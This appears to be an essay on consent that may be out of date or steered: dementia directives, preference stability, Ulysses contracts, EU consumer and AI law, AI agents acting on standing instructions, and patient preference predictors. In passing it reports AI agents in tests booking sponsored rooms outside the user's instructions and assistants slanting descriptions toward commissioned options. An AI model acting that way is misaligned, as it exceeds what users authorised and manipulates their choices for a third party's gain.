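The best-known example concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that she once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

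Dworkin would honour the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as Margo's enjoyment of painting, from critical interests, which concern whether her life as a whole goes well by her own convictions. She can no longer form such convictions, but he thinks she still has an interest in the ones she lived by. He also argues that we respect people's choices mainly so that they can shape their lives according to their own values, and not because they know what is good for them, since we let people make choices that are plainly bad for them. Margo's directive was one of the ways she shaped her life, so he thinks it should be respected for the same reason.

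The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should protect the interests Margo has now, and that many people don't plan their lives around the unified story that Dworkin's argument depends on. In *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons to limit dementia directives: barriers to informed choice, how poorly people predict their quality of life with dementia, and possible harm to people living with it.

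Two of these reasons are doubts about whether the directive meets the conditions of consent. A surgeon has to explain an operation before the patient signs, but Margo could have signed her directive without anyone explaining dementia to her. Better counselling would help with that, but it would do nothing about the harm to a contented woman who dies of a treatable illness. The two writers disagree mainly about this harm. Dworkin accepts that she loses something, but thinks her critical interests matter more.

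Margo might happily swallow the antibiotic, but she hasn't consented if she doesn't understand what she is accepting. Dresser's case therefore rests on Margo's present welfare, not on a new decision that cancels her earlier one. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dresser's and Dworkin's. She argues that many people with dementia can still value things, not just enjoy them, and that their present values then deserve the respect Dworkin gives only to earlier ones.

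In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal binds doctors as a present refusal would. But under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, it doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient failed to anticipate circumstances that would have affected her decision. A lawyer could argue that Margo's happiness is such a circumstance.

### How stable end-of-life preferences are

Patients often change their minds about end-of-life care while they can still express their wishes. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2014 review found that most patients' preferences were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their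 goals or preferences during the study.

These figures depend on how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed even once, and among the better studies, each extra interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share who had changed. Ordinary inconsistency alone would produce a similar pattern. If, at each new interview, 10% of the patients who had not yet changed gave a different answer for no particular reason, 10% would count as unstable after two interviews and 47% after seven. The review did not separate such noise from real changes of mind.

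Noise can't explain all the changes, because they were related to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. In one study, patients with an inaccurate view of their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. They needed a clearer explanation before anyone relied on their new answer. After a stay in hospital, other patients changed their minds about where they wanted to die, and they may have learned something about hospitals from the stay. In another study, patients with no clear initial preference about where to die were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely.

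A directive might hold for longer if it stated general aims rather than particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about how important it was to extend their lives, compared with at least 80% for each of five other aims, such as comfort and independence. But most people rated those five aims as important throughout, which left less room for change. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and specific preferences.

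All of this evidence comes from people who could still answer questions. It shows that a directive can be out of date before the person who wrote it loses capacity, but it doesn't show what somebody in Margo's condition would choose if she could.

### Agreements that bind a later self

Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is an agreement in which a patient asks in advance to be treated during a future episode of illness, even if she objects at the time. For example, someone with bipolar disorder may know that when she is manic, she refuses medication and spends her savings.

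A woman who has been manic before has a stronger case for binding herself in advance than Margo does, because she knows what she is deciding about. Unlike Margo, she will also recover, and can then say whether the doctors were right to overrule her and change the agreement if they weren't.

The main difficulty is telling illness from a change of mind. A patient who signs a treatment agreement in January and refuses medication in March may be manic, or she may have decided that the side effects are not worth it. If the agreement lists the warning signs of her episodes, such as three nights without sleep, doctors are less likely to mistake disagreement for illness. Unless she has lost some capacity to decide, it is hard to see why the agreement should carry more authority than her later refusal.

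### Choices nobody can fully assess beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach someone what a thing is like, when she could not have learned it otherwise, and also change what she cares about. Having a first child may do both. Paul compares deciding whether to have such an experience to deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love their new lives, but their judgment reflects what they care about now that they are vampires.

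The usual way to make a decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that this fails here because people can't know what the outcome would be like for them, and their later selves may judge it by different preferences. Paul suggests people can instead choose partly based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

One objection is that other people's experience is still evidence. If 90 of 100 similar patients are glad they had an operation, a new patient has good reason to have it, even if she can't imagine the result. But some of the 90 may be glad because the operation, or living with its effects, changed what they wanted, and she may not want that change.

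A reasonable standard for informed consent is that the patient understands the risks, hears what others have reported, and realises that she cannot know some of the outcome in advance. If she also had to know what the experience is like, nobody could consent to a first pregnancy or an amputation. Her consent can therefore be valid even if she cannot predict well what she will want afterwards.

Paul's argument supports Dresser's doubts about whether healthy people can predict life with dementia, but it does less damage to Dworkin's view. Margo was wrong if she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. But if she refused because she didn't want her life to end in dementia, however pleasant it felt, her happiness doesn't show that she made a mistake.

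### Consent under steering

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must actively express it, so leaving a pre-ticked box alone is not enough. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and it must keep its request for consent distinct from other matters. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if the company makes a service conditional on data that the service doesn't need.

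Under the GDPR, a person who consents to a company's use of her data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make the company's earlier use of her data unlawful. The GDPR thus treats consent as a continuing permission that she can end, unlike a promise.

According to Usercentrics' *What to Know About the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus Package*, the Council, which represents European governments, agreed its negotiating position on changes to cookie consent rules in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. The Council wants people to be able to refuse cookies with a single click, and companies to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again.

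For purchases, the main rules are in the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care that a trader owes consumers and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A trader distorts behaviour in this sense by appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, which leads the consumer to make a decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". This definition was unchanged in the text in force in September 2026.

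In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the rules cover the decision to buy and any decision directly related to it, such as entering the shop.

Experiments with random assignment measure something very close to this. In the ebook study, the sales pitch led many readers to make a choice they would not otherwise have made. That alone would not make the pitch unlawful in Europe, because the Directive allows ordinary advertising and obvious exaggeration. A regulator would also have to show that the pitch impaired informed choice. Hiding the commercial motive would be good evidence of that, since the Directive treats it as misleading if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision. So would the invented praise from critics, because authorities can require traders to back up factual claims. Impairment would be harder to show for the labelled version.

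Even if the assistant broke these rules, the traveller's booking would not automatically be void, because the Directive leaves the validity of contracts to other law. A later amendment does require member states to give harmed consumers remedies, including ending the contract where appropriate.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the Directive with a regulation that carries over its substance. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the proposal would also prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The existing ban on such designs covers only online platforms. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

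The EU's AI Act contains a narrower prohibition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
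- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator need not prove that a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect on behaviour is enough. But the harm must be significant, which probably excludes most of the steering in the shopping experiments. A reader who ends up with her second-favourite ebook loses very little, as does a traveller who spends one noisy night by the harbour. An assistant that talked someone into a ruinous loan would be a more plausible target for enforcement.

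The prohibition has applied since February 2025. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to meet other duties but did not suspend or defer the existing prohibitions, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments also added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026.

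### Standing instructions to AI agents

Suppose the traveller tells an AI agent to book the quietest guesthouse under £100 whenever she has a meeting on the coast. She has consented in advance only to bookings that fit this description. If the agent books a sponsored place that doesn't fit it, as agents in some tests did, she hasn't consented to that booking, even if she ends up liking the room.

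New facts can also make it doubtful whether an agent that faithfully follows her instructions still has the authority to act. If she has recorded how much weight she gives each factor, the agent can at least recognise when a new fact, such as the closure of a noisy bar, reverses her own ranking, and ask her before it books. It can't tell from her old weights that she has come to care more about views. An expiry date on the instruction would deal with that, though she would have to answer an occasional question.

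Slanted questions, like those about the headphones, can also steer a shopper before the agent acts. A shopper who answers them authorises a purchase without knowing which trade-off her answers settle, so her consent is weak even if she answers honestly.

The woman who told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asked for some, resembles the patient with a Ulysses contract, except that hunger doesn't take away her capacity to decide. The assistant has good reason to remind her of the rule, or to impose a short delay if she agreed to one, but little reason to refuse indefinitely, because she is entitled to cancel her own instruction.

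Consumer law may not fit these cases well. The Directive protects decisions "taken by a consumer", meaning a human being. If a false countdown deceives an agent that a consumer instructed months ago, it isn't obvious whose decision the trader has distorted. A court could treat the agent's purchase as the consumer's, since she has to pay for it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the new proposal would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

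### Predicting what a patient would want

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to cover the decision that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide. In many countries the surrogate must use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity, and the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer.

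Surrogates get the answer wrong in about a third of cases, according to a review that the same article cites. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to build it from large surveys about hypothetical illnesses. A newer proposal, the personalised predictor, would be a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and other writing.

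*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends using a model to predict a patient's preferences when no option is medically superior and the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks. It adds that surrogates find these decisions very stressful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies with a dilemma. If a patient wrote to her sister about their father's last weeks on a ventilator, the family can read the letter, which has more context than a model's summary. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model can only produce a plausible answer based on what other people tend to want.

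The dilemma is a persuasive objection to a model that simulates the patient's answer, but a less persuasive one to software that finds the letter among twenty years of messages and shows it to the family, who might never have found it themselves.

Changing preferences also limit the accuracy of any predictor, and better data about the past would not remove this limit. If 30% of patients change their minds, a model that perfectly reproduced everyone's last recorded answer would still be wrong about what 30% of them want now. Surrogates have a similar error rate, although the two figures come from different studies and measure different things.

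Even a correct prediction that a patient would agree to a treatment is not consent and lacks the authority of a signed form, because the patient has done nothing to permit the treatment. The prediction is evidence for whoever has the legal power to decide, who can still weigh it against how the patient seems to feel now. A model trained on Margo's old letters would presumably predict that she would refuse antibiotics, but Dresser's objection would still apply.

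### Asking again, waiting and disclosing

When consent may be out of date, asking again gives a more recent answer, but that answer may need replacing too. In three trials, discussing future care between interviews made no significant difference to how often patients changed their preferences. Murali and colleagues conclude that care planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on earlier records.

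Repeated requests can also steer people. Suppose someone refuses tracking, and there is a 10% chance she will agree each time she is asked again. If the company asks every month until she agrees, there is a 72% chance she will do so within a year. If it has to wait four months between requests, the chance is 27%. The Council's proposed limit would make a large difference, at least if people agree because they are tired of being asked. A fair system would also remind those who agreed that they can withdraw.

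A waiting period helps most when the influence wears off. The favourable conversations about social media had lost some, but not all, of their effect three weeks later, so a delay is only a partial remedy for persuasion. Delay also reduces the pull of immediate rewards, but it doesn't help with a false belief unless someone corrects it in the meantime.

European consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates. The traveller would have to rely on the guesthouse's cancellation policy. A pause before payment would probably protect her better anyway, because cancelling takes effort and people tend to think more highly of an option once they have chosen it.

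Disclosure matters to consent even when it changes nobody's choice. It looks weak if we judge it only by whether people choose differently, since sponsorship labels left most of the assistant's influence in place and a table of privacy facts did not lead MIT students to follow their stated concern for privacy. But a traveller who knows about the commission and still books the harbour has accepted the deal as it is. Had she not known, she would have accepted something she might have questioned.

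But companies shouldn't be able to use disclosure as a complete defence. An assistant can disclose its commission and still describe the sunrise in four paragraphs and the farm in one flat sentence. To make an informed choice, she also needs a fair description of the farm.
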